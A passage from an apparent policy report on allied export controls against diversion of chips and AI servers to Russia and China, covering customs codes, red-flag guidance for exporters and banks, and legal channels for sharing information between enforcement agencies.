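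The code still does not show that the machine is special. *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026), a ruling by the same agency, assigns the 72-processor rack's full ten-digit American code, 8471.50.0150, to a small circuit board whose main chip combines a central processor with a graphics processor.

A smuggler could exploit these distinctions by taking a server apart. The complete machine has a listed code, but its accelerator boards probably do not when shipped separately. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022) also classified the chassis of an AI system, imported without its processors, under 8473.30. Much of a dismantled server's value could therefore cross a border under unlisted codes, with every piece truthfully declared.

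The allies built the list around missiles and drones, so they were right to rank a microcontroller above a rack of computers. Someone looking for AI chips on their way to China would need to reverse that ranking.

### Adding performance to the code

In January 2026 the United States showed one way around the problem, though for a different purpose. President Trump's proclamation in the Federal Register, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), imposed a 25 percent duty on a narrow group of advanced chips and products containing them. It exempted imports for many domestic uses, including data centres.

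The government used customs codes and a performance test to define which products the tariff covers. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff on certain advanced* lists codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. The first two are on the Common High Priority List, and the third covers accelerator boards. A product under these codes is subject to the duty only if it contains a chip with the specified performance. The specifications in JD Supra's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232* include a total processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500, combined with a range for memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its score is roughly 989 × 16 = 15,800, which is within the processing range. An ordinary server has the same customs code but is not subject to this duty.

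This works because the importer is in the United States, knows what it has bought and can expect an audit. An officer in a transit country has only the declaration and perhaps a model name, and would have to look up the performance. A trader who means to divert the goods can falsify the model name as easily as the buyer. Even so, combining a code with a performance threshold would leave honest exporters, banks and customs services with far fewer shipments to examine.

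### Too much trade, false codes and old evidence

Critics of the list can point first to the volume of lawful trade under its codes. Risinger and colleagues found that Russia bought a nearly negligible share of the sanctioning countries' exports of listed goods before and after the restrictions. China buys so much of them that onward sales to Russia do not show up in the totals. The researchers consider it unrealistic to separate lawful exports from re-exports in trade with Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey.

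Officials do not treat a listed code as proof of evasion. The E5 asks exporters to examine the customer as well as the product, and the G7 warns that no single sign establishes evasion. To limit the burden, BIS recommended that exporters obtain signed assurances at least for the nine most sensitive codes when the buyer is outside the coalition, according to Crowell & Moring. This works reasonably well for a manufacturer that knows its customers and can ask them questions. It helps port officers less, because they may see only a carton and an unfamiliar company name, and the nine codes still include every kind of integrated circuit.

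Traders can also declare the wrong code. The list is public, so the people it is meant to stop can see which codes to avoid. The G7 treats it as a warning sign when an unlisted code is used to hide a listed product, or when the code changes between export and import. A false customs declaration is generally an offence in itself, so a transit country that has no sanctions on Russia may still have grounds to hold the goods.

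But a mismatch can be innocent. In the *Atlas Power* case, American customs accepted one code for the mining board and government lawyers later defended another, although nobody disputed what the board was. Two honest customs services could easily classify a similar product differently. The declared figures are also an uncertain guide to what Russia receives. KSE's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume of military-use* (2026) found much larger flows in individual import records than in official export statistics, above all for Hong Kong.

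A list based on battlefield finds is bound to lag behind the trade. Russia has to buy a component, build it into a weapon and fire the weapon before anyone can recover the part. Officials then need time to identify it and agree on a code. The first version of the full list came out about 15 months after the invasion, although BIS and the US Treasury's financial crimes unit had already warned companies about specific goods in June 2022.

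The European Commission says the list "is not static", and the British government calls it "living". The partners enlarged it twice between the summer of 2023 and February 2024 but have not publicly changed it since, even though their legal restrictions have continued to grow. In April 2026 the European Union restricted more goods that Russia had used in the war or that help it make military systems, including laboratory glassware and high-performance lubricants. A later package from the Council of the European Union covers drone launch systems and servomotors, the small motors that move a drone's control surfaces. An exporter who checks only the priority list would not learn that these drone parts have become a concern.

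Delays in amending the list matter less for chips because their tariff codes are broad, although that breadth causes problems elsewhere. If Russian engineers replace one microcontroller with a newer model, the replacement still falls under HS code 8542.31, so the list does not need amending. Delays matter more for products in categories the list omits. Adding all of those categories would not be a good solution, because each new code adds lawful trade to check and makes the list less selective.

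### No allied list for AI chips

The allies have published no comparable list for AI chips bound for China. In BIS's index of guidance for industry, the joint papers with the E5 and the G7 concern Russia, and BIS issued the papers on AI chips on its own. Its May 2025 guidance on diversion identifies the goods by control numbers, such as 3A090.a and 4A090.a, and contains no HS codes. American chip companies know these numbers well, but a customs officer in Malaysia is unlikely to find them on an import declaration.

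A list of codes for China would be easy to draft. It could start with 8542.31 for bare chips, 8473.30 for accelerator boards and 8471.50 for servers, with 8471.80 as a precaution. But the codes would be much less useful for spotting illegal shipments than they are for Russia. A coalition country's officer who finds 8542.31 on a shipment to Russia has good reason to stop it, because the sanctions cover cheap chips as well as advanced ones. Shipments to China under the same code are usually ordinary, lawful trade.

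An allied list for AI chips would therefore need performance thresholds or the names of particular models. To write it, the governments would have to agree on which chips China may buy, but their thresholds and licensing policies have differed. They did not face this difficulty with the Russia list because they had restricted the goods before they chose the codes.

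## Joint alerts and red flags: how guidance enlists exporters and banks

The Common High Priority List shows sellers which goods Russia's weapons makers want, but not which customers will pass them on. Allied governments try to help sellers identify those customers by publishing joint guidance for companies, universities and banks. Much of this guidance consists of red flags, which are warning signs that a customer or an order may involve diversion.

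In their 2023 paper, the Export Enforcement Five warned that ignoring the recommendations could lead to fines or criminal charges. Guidance itself creates no offence, so a prosecutor would have to base any charge on a national export control or sanctions law. Guidance still matters legally because liability often depends on what the seller knew, and a published warning makes it harder to plead ignorance.

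### What the seller knew

An American distributor usually needs no licence to sell ordinary chips to a trading company in Dubai. The sale becomes a violation if the distributor knows the trader will send the chips on to Russia without a licence.

Under the export rules, knowledge includes certainty and also "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen, as BIS (2024) reminded companies in guidance issued on 10 July 2024. Officials can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. According to the blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement, the export rules have contained this test since 1996, and the American law against foreign bribery has used it since 1988 to reach companies that pay bribes through agents. BIS applied the test in a $5.8 million settlement with an American company in August 2024, according to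 Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls 'Loopholes' Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance*.

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* explains how a seller should act under this test. A seller who sees no red flags can generally take the customer's word and has no duty to investigate. Once a red flag appears, the seller must ask about the end use, the end user and the destination. The sale can go ahead if the answers explain the red flag; otherwise, the seller should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application. One employee's knowledge can count as the company's. A company that tells its sales staff not to ask where goods are going gains no protection, and BIS would usually treat the instruction as an aggravating factor.

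The other four members of the E5 have their own tests for liability. In Britain, a company accused of supplying restricted goods to Russia has a defence if it did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, where they were going. Reasonable cause for suspicion is a lower standard than awareness of a high probability, so a published red flag may count for more in a British court. Australian sanctions law can hold a company liable regardless of what it knew, unless the company proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Canada's sanctions statute punishes wilful breaches, which are harder to prove. New Zealand has its own sanctions and customs offences. The five governments' joint guidance did not align these tests, so a seller who ignores a warning may face different consequences in London and Toronto.

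### The E5 guidance of September 2023

The five governments began with export data for the nine codes in tiers 1 and 2. Among importers outside the Global Export Control Coalition, they found three patterns that suggested diversion. Some companies had received no exports at all before 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion. Others had received exports, but none under the nine codes. A third group had already been buying these goods and then bought far more.

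An exporter cannot easily look for these patterns because it sees only its own sales. A customer that is new to one distributor may have bought the same chips from a rival for ten years. The governments therefore recommended checks that a single company can make. For a new customer outside the coalition, the exporter should find out when the company was founded, whether its business fits the order, and whether its address and website look genuine. The exporter should ask more questions if the customer is a trading company that is run from a private home or has no website. For existing customers, the exporter should look for unusual jumps in the volume or value of orders and for goods that do not suit the customer's business.

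The paper also lists nine red flags, several of which depend on the date of the invasion. This made sense in September 2023, when a company founded after the invasion was at most 19 months old. By December 2026 such a company could be more than four and a half years old, and many honest companies now fit the description. A diverter can also avoid the founding-date flag by buying an older company that has stopped trading.

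### Signed certificates and lists of names

BIS's *Best Practice*, published two days after the E5 paper, includes a sample of the signed certificate the agency recommends for the nine codes. The buyer states whether it will use the goods, build them into something else, keep them in stock or resell them, and names the next customer or end user if known. The buyer also promises not to supply Russia or Belarus and to pass the same conditions on to later buyers.

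A smuggler can sign the certificate falsely, so it is more useful with an honest wholesaler who has never thought about where the chips go next. It also gives investigators a written statement to compare with what happened. BIS says that a customer's refusal to answer may be a red flag too. But a seller with other reasons for suspicion cannot rely on the signature alone, because American rules require the seller to check what the customer says when there is a red flag.

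In July 2024, BIS went further and advised anyone selling goods on the priority list to check all parties to the sale against the website of the Trade Integrity Project, an initiative of the UK-based Open-Source Centre. The site lists companies in third countries that have shipped priority goods to Russia, according to public trade data. If there is a match, the seller should look closely at the customer before going ahead, though the match does not make the sale illegal.

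BIS also names suspects privately. It sends some companies a "supplier list" of foreign parties that appear to have diverted goods, whether or not the recipient has dealt with them. In a "red flag" letter, it warns a company that one of its customers may have illegally re-exported the same type of item that the customer bought from it. The company can still sell to that customer if it resolves the concern. If it sells without doing so, BIS will treat the warning as an aggravating factor. Only an "is informed" letter imposes a licence requirement. Michael Huneke, a lawyer at Hughes Hubbard, said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS List Shows Companies Suspected of Shipping Controlled Items to Russia* (2024) that there could hardly be a clearer sign of high probability than a warning from one's own government.

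More than 20 American companies received letters that together named over 600 foreign parties, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024) put the number of suppliers at nearly 700 and reported that a BIS spokesperson would not say why the agency had not published them. Publication would give suspects an early reason to change their names and could harm a company that BIS had listed by mistake. Without publication, though, a trader rejected by a manufacturer that got a letter can try a distributor that did not. The Trade Integrity Project's database, which exporters in any country can search, partly reduces this problem because it lists many of the same companies.

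### The G7 guidance of September 2024

A different group, the G7's Sub-Working Group on Export Control Enforcement, issued the next joint guidance on 24 September 2024. The G7 had set up the group a year earlier within the Enforcement Coordination Mechanism. The United States, Britain and Canada belong to both the G7 and the E5, while Australia and New Zealand belong only to the E5.

The G7 added signs that a seller could find with some research. For example, a customer may have removed links to Russia from its website since 2022, or run the site from a Russian internet address. A buyer in Russia may drop out at the last minute and be replaced by a company in another country. The payment may come from a country with no other connection to the sale.

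The G7 also told companies to search sanctions lists for a customer's name and address separately. A match for the address alone can point to a shell company, since one office may serve as the registered address of many firms. If doubts remain after further questions, the company should refuse the order and inform its own country's authorities. Reporting matters because a trader refused by one company can place the same order with another.

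### What banks can add

Banks see who pays for the goods. In the United States, they must report transactions that may involve a crime to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) in confidential suspicious activity reports. FinCEN and BIS issued joint alerts about evasion of the Russia controls in June 2022 and May 2023. In November 2023, the two agencies widened the subject to evasion of US export controls anywhere in the world and gave banks a new key term to include in their reports, according to Abdelhady's *BIS Guidance to Financial Institutions*. Analysts can search for the term to find reports about export controls without reading all those about fraud and drug money.

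One of the E5's red flags is an end user who makes small payments from one foreign account to several suppliers of similar goods. Each supplier sees only a modest order, but a bank that handles several of the payments may notice that they are connected.

A bank often does not know what goods are being shipped. According to the law firm MassPoint, BIS accepts that exporters generally know more than banks about whether the export rules cover an item, but banks may not rely on a customer's assurances when they have reason to know that these are false. Banks that finance trade are better placed to check, because they may see the invoices and shipping documents as well as the payment. The FinCEN alerts also come from a US agency, while a trader's own bank in Dubai answers to a different regulator. Britain's National Economic Crime Centre has published its own alert on exports of high-risk goods.

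### An order for 20,000 microcontrollers

In an invented example, a small distributor in Ohio receives an order in October 2024 for 20,000 microcontrollers, a tier 1 product, worth $80,000. The buyer is a trading company in Dubai, founded in June 2022, that the distributor has never dealt with. The buyer offers the normal price and will pay from its own account. It wants delivery to a freight forwarder's warehouse and says its customers are appliance makers whose names are confidential. The table applies the E5's nine red flags to the order.

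| Red flag | What the distributor finds | Raised? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for dual-use goods by a company outside the coalition, founded after the invasion | Based in Dubai, founded June 2022 | Yes |
| New customer of that age and location that trades in tier 1 or 2 goods | The same facts, and it deals in chips | Yes |
| Existing customer that had not received these goods before the invasion and now sends them to transshipment points | The customer is new | Does not apply |
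| Existing customer outside the E5 whose orders for these goods jumped after the invasion | The customer is new | Does not apply |
| Customer withholds details of its bank, shippers, owners or end users | It will not name the end users | Yes |
| One end user's foreign account makes small payments to several similar suppliers | The distributor sees only its own payment | Unknown |
| Consignee has no evident use for the goods | The consignee is a freight forwarder | Yes |
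| Customer pays far above the market price | The price is normal | No |
| Name or address resembles that of a sanctioned party | No match for the name, but a listed company has an office in the same building | Possibly |

The order raises four flags, but the first two rest on almost the same facts. Every honest chip trader founded in Dubai since the invasion would raise them too. Small traders also often use freight forwarders. The missing end user is more serious, because without a name the distributor cannot judge whether the chips suit their supposed purpose.

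A careful distributor holds the order and asks for a business licence, a signed certificate and the name of the appliance maker. Suppose the trader then names an air-conditioner factory in Sharjah. The distributor finds the factory in a company register and calls the number on the factory's website, not the one the trader supplied. A purchasing manager confirms that the factory buys chips from the trader. A search of the Trade Integrity Project finds nothing.

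The distributor could offer to ship half the chips directly to the factory, and the rest once the factory confirms that the first half has arrived. If the trader insists on the warehouse and cannot give a good reason, the distributor should refuse the sale and report it, or apply to BIS for a licence. If the trader agrees, the distributor can reasonably go ahead and keep a record of its checks.

Even then, the distributor does not know how many chips the factory needs, or whether the purchasing manager has an arrangement with the trader. The trader may have placed similar orders with five other distributors. It may be missing from the database only because it has not yet sent anything to Russia, or because it did so under another name. The distributor has made diversion less likely and could justify the sale if investigators later found one of the chips in a drone, but it cannot track the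 chips once they leave the factory.

### An American set of red flags for AI chips

The guidance on AI chips that BIS published on 13 May 2025 contains 11 red flags. No ally signed it, and none of the other E5 members appears to have published an equivalent.

BIS adapted some red flags from the Russia guidance, replacing the date of the invasion with October 2022, when the chip restrictions began. A customer raises a flag if it received no advanced AI chips before then, or if it has received many more since. These flags are weak evidence of diversion because demand for AI chips soared worldwide after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so most honest buyers would raise one or the other.

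The signs about the data centre are more useful. A seller should be suspicious if the buyer will not say where it will install the chips, or if the data centre cannot confirm that it could run them. BIS also advises sellers to find out where the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, and to ask firms that rent out computing power whether their users are Chinese companies. It recommends visiting the data centre or relying on an independent auditor, and checking more carefully any site with 10 megawatts or more for servers containing these chips. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts would run about 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips, before allowing for cooling.

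Few distributors would fly to Sharjah for a site visit over an $80,000 order, but the trip costs little compared with a sale of AI servers worth many millions. But the visitor sees the site on only one day, and the owner may move the servers afterwards.

No allies signed the guidance, so its legal effect is limited. An ally's prosecutors would still need an offence under their own law. But BIS can put pressure on foreign companies through the Entity List. It warned that it could list them for training AI models that might support Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, even if they had broken no export rule. In *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability-Based Enforcement*, the law firm Hughes Hubbard expected the agency to apply the knowledge test more widely. BIS has since made part of the guidance binding through a licence rule for data centres, which Morrison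 Foerster described in November 2026.

### Relying on companies

Governments rely on exporters because, when a sale needs no licence, the seller may be the only person who examines the order before the goods leave. Axelrod, then head of enforcement at BIS, said the agency "can't succeed by end-use checks and investigations alone", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says*.

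Many sellers have little capacity for this work. An article on NYU Compliance & Enforcement argues that even an international company of modest size wastes effort by checking every business partner equally and should focus on the greatest risks, such as a large rise in sales to countries known for transshipment to Russia. If the Ohio distributor makes a 10 percent margin, it earns $8,000 on the microcontrollers, and a few days of calls and searches would use up much of that. The guidance is therefore easiest to follow for large companies that sell expensive goods, but Russia's buyers want cheap chips.

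Sellers also have a reason not to look closely, because one that asks difficult questions may lose the order to a competitor that does not. The knowledge test is meant to remove that competitor's advantage, but it works only if investigators later trace the goods and show what the seller knew or avoided learning. Proving this usually takes internal messages or a witness. The same question arises over what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of its chips.

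A small company that has never heard of the red flags can learn about them through officials' training, visits and conferences. BIS was expanding this outreach when the joint guidance began. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Reviewing Compliance Programs Amid Rise in Enforcement Scrutiny, Lawyer Says* (2023) saw a "deliberate uptick" in it. In 2024 BIS extended its programme for universities to 40 institutions and issued new guidance for freight forwarders and banks, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025).

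It has since done less. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports a decline in public engagement amid heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown. In *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that penalties were rising while government training and outreach had slowed. A November 2026 analysis by Powers, also for CSIS, describes the same shift towards enforcement and away from industry. In that analysis, experts from CSIS and the University of Georgia propose four steps to keep the burden on companies manageable.

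Outreach has continued. The U.S. Commercial Service's webinar series *Export Compliance Essentials* ran in spring 2026, with government speakers and an introductory session on BIS. But more cuts may be coming. In December 2026, Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reported objections from both parties to a proposed cut in the agency's budget.

Higher penalties may be enough to make a large manufacturer hire more compliance staff, but they have less effect on a small distributor that learns about the red flags only when an investigator calls. Small distributors may also respond by refusing all orders from places like Dubai, which would stop some diversion but also cut off honest customers.

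The slowdown also affects sellers who follow the rules. A company that cannot resolve a red flag can apply for a licence, but Miller & Chevalier found that BIS was processing applications more slowly on average. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* draws on answers from 31 technology exporters recruited through industry associations, so it probably reflects large companies more than small distributors. A seller who expects a long wait has more reason to abandon a lawful sale or to accept an innocent explanation for the red flag too easily.

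## Information sharing between agencies: channels, bilateral agreements and legal limits

If an Ohio distributor refuses a Dubai trader's order and reports it to BIS, the trader can place the same order in Toronto the next day. A Canadian border officer could watch for the shipment if BIS passed on the trader's name. But American law restricts what BIS can release, Canadian law restricts what the officer can send back, and both countries may be unable to use each other's information in court.

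How easily agencies can share information depends mainly on what it is. They can send a description of a smuggling method to almost any friendly government, but a prosecutor who wants to show a jury a bank statement from abroad needs to make a formal request, which can take a year.

### What agencies have to share

Trend reports describe the goods, routes and methods that diverters favour, without naming anyone. Analysts at licensing, customs and financial agencies write them, and few laws prevent agencies from exchanging them. Under Department of Justice Canada's *Customs Act* (1985), for example, officials may share customs information if they reasonably believe that it does not identify any person. The United States and the European Union began by sharing this kind of material. Axelrod (2023) said in *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery* that the two had piloted an exchange on Russian diversion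 tactics. A trend report can help port officers decide which cargo to inspect first, but it does not give them grounds to hold a particular carton.

Customs services hold shipment records, such as declarations, invoices and cargo manifests. Many countries protect these records by statute because they name the buyer and seller and often show the price, which competitors would like to see. Some records are for sale, however. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement, Compliance, Regulatory Efforts Reflect Expanded Role for BIS*, BIS encouraged American companies to buy commercial datasets of Russian imports. An agency can discuss purchased data with an ally without breaking customs secrecy, but a court may want better proof that the entries are genuine.

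Licence files are more sensitive because they show what a company plans to sell, to whom and for what purpose, along with officials' assessments. They may also give clues about what intelligence agencies know. Since October 2024, BIS has automatically screened the foreign parties to licence applications against certain intelligence holdings. Axelrod (2024), in *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks*, said that in two months the system had screened more than 7,300 applications and flagged over 420 for further review. Anyone who knew which applications were flagged could start to guess who was under surveillance.

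Evidence for court includes bank statements, certified customs declarations, messages from a suspect's phone and witness testimony. Police and prosecutors may already have it, or may need a judge's order to get it from a bank or company. They have to show where each item came from and that nobody has altered it, so how it crosses the border matters as much as its content.

| Material | Who holds it | Sensitivity | Usual route |
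|---|---|---|---|
| Trend reports | Analysts at licensing, customs and financial agencies | Low, if they identify nobody | Meetings and agency memoranda |
| Shipment and customs records | Customs services | Commercial secrets, often with statutory protection | Customs mutual assistance agreements |
| Licence files on named companies | Licensing agencies | High: business plans and traces of intelligence | Agency memoranda, where secrecy law allows |
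| Evidence fit for court | Customs, police, prosecutors, banks and companies | High while a case is open | Mutual legal assistance treaties; customs agreements for customs documents |

### How a request travels

A customs mutual assistance agreement commits two customs services to help each other investigate breaches of customs law. The US customs service's page *Customs Mutual Assistance Agreements (CMAA)* notes that US and foreign courts recognise these agreements as a legal basis for cooperation. The US-British agreement took effect in January 2021, and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Mutual Assistance in Customs Matters between their Customs Administrations* (2021) contains the full text.

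Suppose American agents suspect that servers exported to a British company never reached its premises. They write to HMRC, the British tax and customs authority, with the facts, the suspected offence, the names of the people involved and the reason for asking. In an emergency they can telephone first, but they must confirm the request in writing within 10 business days. HMRC checks that British law allows it to help. It can then report whether the servers entered Britain lawfully and give their value, destination and status. HMRC can also question witnesses and suspects, and may let American officials attend. If the case goes to trial, it can certify copies of the documents and authorise a customs officer to testify.

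The agreement sets no deadline for answering a request. HMRC can refuse a request that would harm British sovereignty, security or another substantive national interest, and can postpone one that would interfere with its own investigation, but it has to give reasons.

The American parties to this agreement are Customs and Border Protection and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), not BIS, so BIS agents who want HMRC's records under it must go through one of those agencies. The obvious choice is Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's investigative arm, which signed a memorandum with BIS in March 2024 to expand their joint work on export control cases, according to ICE's *HSI, US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security Sign New* (2024). Britain's licensing unit is also outside the agreement, although HMRC may forward a request that another agency is better placed to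 answer.

A mutual legal assistance treaty connects justice ministries and prosecutors. An American prosecutor who wants a Toronto trader's bank records drafts a request with the investigators, and the Department of Justice sends it to its Canadian counterpart. Lawyers there check it against the treaty and Canadian law, then ask a judge to order the bank to produce the records. A court must also approve sending the records abroad.

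Investigators use this route mainly to get a judge's order, because a customs service usually cannot get a bank's records simply by asking. The process is slow. A review group that President Obama appointed reported in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Some treaties also require, at least for searches, that the conduct be a crime in both countries (dual criminality).

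Agencies can also sign a memorandum with each other. The sanctions offices OFAC and OFSI signed one on exchanging information in October 2024, according to Global Relay's *Sanctions enforcement boosted as MOU between OFSI and OFAC strengthens information sharing* (2025). OFAC signed another with Switzerland's economic affairs secretariat in May 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *OFAC and Switzerland's State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) Issue Memorandum*. A memorandum sets out whom officials can contact, what they can request and how the shared information will be protected. It usually creates no binding duty, and it cannot override a secrecy statute or compel a bank to disclose its records. Investigators therefore tend to treat what they receive as a lead to confirm by other means.

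A liaison officer posted in a partner's country can ask officials there in person. The host's secrecy laws still limit what those officials can share, and the liaison officer has no power to search or arrest anyone there. But the officer can often find out in an afternoon whether a record exists and which agency has it. That saves weeks if the formal request would otherwise have gone to the wrong office.

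The speeds below are rough estimates, since governments rarely publish figures for these routes.

| Route | Likely speed | Use at trial |
|---|---|---|
| Customs mutual assistance agreement | Days to months | Yes, with certified copies and customs witnesses |
| Mutual legal assistance treaty | Months, sometimes more than a year | Yes; this is its main purpose |
| Agency memorandum | Hours to weeks | Usually a lead only |
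| Liaison officer | Minutes to days | Usually a lead only |

The fastest channels produce the material that is hardest to use in court, so competent investigators use more than one. A liaison officer learns that a customs declaration exists, officials at the port hold the goods, and a formal request for a certified copy of the declaration follows. This works only if local law lets the officials hold goods based on a lead.

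### The United States and Canada

An agreement in force since January 1985 obliges the American and Canadian customs services to help each other. The Commission of Inquiry into Money Laundering in British Columbia's *Overview Report* (2020) reproduces it in full. The agreement covers every law the two services enforce, which is broad enough to include export controls at the border. The services provide assistance for use "in all proceedings, whether judicial, administrative or investigative". Each must keep what it receives confidential and needs the other's written consent to use it for purposes outside the agreement.

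The United States and Canada signed a separate memorandum on exchanging import data in 1987. The data matters for ordinary chips because American exporters generally do not have to file an export declaration for goods that will stay in Canada, unless the sale needs a licence. If a distributor in Buffalo sells microcontrollers that need no licence to a Toronto trader, the Canadian import record may be the only customs record of the sale.

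BIS joined the relationship more visibly after the invasion of Ukraine. In June 2022, BIS and the Canada Border Services Agency (2022) promised to share information, to verify and audit exports before and after shipment, and to inspect, detain and seize goods. They said they would use their existing powers and announced no new ones. Senior officials from the two agencies then began meeting every quarter.

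From that summer, BIS analysts took turns working in Ottawa, where they dealt daily with the border agency, Global Affairs Canada and the Mounted Police. By December 2024, Axelrod said a permanent analyst was in place. The 1985 agreement could hardly have been the basis for these postings, because it allows customs services to exchange staff only to learn each other's procedures and techniques, and BIS is not a customs service.

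During one of the temporary postings, BIS and the border agency's counter-proliferation unit worked with American customs to stop a shipment of drone antennas on the tarmac in Alaska. Axelrod cited this as proof that the partnership was already working. The case is good evidence that a posted analyst can pass on information in time to stop an air shipment. But the antennas were still on American soil, so American officers could hold them under American law, and Canada presumably contributed information. The case is weaker evidence of what happens when the goods are in Canada and only an American rule forbids the next sale.

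Canadian officers can enforce some of Canada's own rules on American goods. Axelrod pointed out that Canada has restricted shipments of American-origin goods to Iran since 1997, so a diverter cannot get around the US embargo simply by sending them through Montreal. BIS also shares findings from its end-use checks abroad, which Global Affairs can consider when it decides on a permit. These findings can be useful even without a prosecution, because Canada can refuse the permit.

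Canada also has a customs assistance agreement with China, in force since May 2015. The agreement allows officials to cooperate, but China has little reason to help Canada enforce chip controls against Chinese buyers.

### Europe, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine

In Europe, BIS partnered with the European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF), which investigates fraud against the EU budget and serious customs fraud. According to Wahl (2023), in *OLAF Signs Arrangements with US Authorities*, the two signed an arrangement in March 2023 on trade in prohibited or restricted goods, agreeing to exchange strategic information and risk analysis and to support each other's investigations. OLAF can compare data from several member states, which is useful when a trader buys chips in Germany and ships them from Lithuania. But it cannot seize the chips or prosecute the trader, so national authorities have to act on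 its findings. For customs records, the United States already had a mutual assistance agreement with the European Community (1997), the EU's predecessor.

The Disruptive Technology Protection Network links the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) with Japan and South Korea. The three countries signed two memoranda of intent at the network's first summit in Washington in April 2024, according to BIS's *The Departments of Justice and Commerce Launch the Disruptive Technology Protection Network* (2024). A memorandum of intent states plans but does not have the force of a treaty. The delegates discussed recent cases and explained their enforcement powers to each other. Each country sent prosecutors, police or customs officials along with officials from its trade ministry.

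*Japan-U.S.-ROK Export Control Enforcement Meeting Held* (2024), from Japan's trade ministry (METI), gives a similar account of the attendance. The teams were still meeting regularly in December 2024. The network's stated purpose extends beyond Russia to any authoritarian or hostile state, so a case about AI chips for China would easily fit it. The texts of BIS's bilateral agreements with the two countries do not appear to be public, so it is hard to judge whether they let officials share licence files or only general information.

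Information from Ukraine mostly comes from chips recovered from Russian weapons, which investigators can try to trace through the manufacturer to the first buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Readout of Assistant Secretary Matthew Axelrod's and Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen's* (2023) describes a visit to Kyiv from 30 October to 1 November 2023. The US officials met Ukraine's prosecutors, security service and foreign intelligence service, and looked at recovered weapons in a justice ministry forensic institute. The two governments discussed sharing information and good forensic practice but did not announce an agreement.

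A photograph of a chip from a missile is enough to warn industry. Forensic practice matters because a prosecutor also needs a witness who can say where the missile fell, who removed the chip and who has kept it since.

Canada has gone beyond discussion, although on a different subject. The Government of Canada's *Agreement between Canada and Ukraine on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Customs Matters* (2025) took effect in April 2026. It gives the two countries' customs services a formal channel, but those services are unlikely to hold the wreckage or the forensic reports.

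### Secrecy laws in three countries

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (U.S. Code, *§ 4820. Enforcement*), licence applications, classification requests and investigative evidence in BIS's files "shall be withheld from public disclosure" unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is "in the national interest". The same protection covers information that BIS obtains or provides under an international agreement. This should reassure allies who fear that a journalist could get their tips through a freedom of information request.

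The provision is less clear about sharing a file confidentially with a foreign agency. This is arguably not a public disclosure, but the Act's detailed rules on sharing cover only US federal agencies. A cautious official would probably ask for a national-interest decision before sending a named company's file abroad, and each such decision takes time.

The protection also has an exception for Congress, so American legislators may see sensitive names that an ally sends to BIS. BIS must give information to a committee with jurisdiction if its chairman or senior minority member asks. The committee can publish confidential material if its full membership decides that keeping it secret would harm the national interest. Since August 2025, BIS has also had to report to two committees on licence applications involving listed companies in China and other arms-embargoed countries. These reports name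 the applicants and end users. The U.S. Code's *§ 4815. Licensing* includes confidentiality clauses for the reports.

Under section 18 of the *Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005*, the default in British customs law is that "Revenue and Customs officials may not disclose information" that HMRC holds in connection with its functions. Judge Mitchell ruled in the Upper Tribunal case *K Gordon v Information Commissioner & Anor* that the ban is not confined to information about taxpayers. An official who wrongly discloses information about an identifiable person can go to prison.

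One way HMRC can still help a foreign investigator is by disclosing information for a criminal investigation or trial abroad, if the matter falls within HMRC's functions. An American inquiry into chips leaving Felixstowe would probably qualify because HMRC enforces British export controls, but an inquiry into the resale of those chips from Malaysia to China might not.

Section 20 of the *Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005* (2005) provides the other legal route. It lets HMRC disclose information to a foreign public authority to prevent or detect crime, if disclosure is in the public interest and meets a British obligation under an agreement on the movement of people, goods or services. The 2021 customs agreement with the United States creates such obligations. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Customs Cooperation and Mutual Assistance in Customs Matters* (2023)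 sets out another agreement, with Canada, which has been in force since October 2022. The Export Enforcement Five's published commitments contain no binding duty, so on their own they would probably not satisfy section 20. When British customs officers share a company's records with the group, they presumably rely on one of these older legal routes.

Canada's ban is just as broad, but its exception for foreign governments is easier to meet. Section 107 of the Customs Act allows disclosure under a treaty or any "other written arrangement" between a Canadian institution and a foreign government, "solely for the purposes set out in that arrangement". An agency memorandum can therefore be enough, but if it mentions only Russia, a border officer who finds servers bound for China may need a different legal basis to tell BIS about them.

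Canadian officials may also give customs information to a foreign criminal court that orders it. But under section 107, nobody can force an official "to give or produce evidence relating to any customs information". If a judge orders it anyway, the minister can appeal immediately, and the appeal suspends the order. An American prosecutor who builds a case on Canadian customs records therefore depends on Canada's continued willingness to provide them.

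### Passing information on, and using it in court

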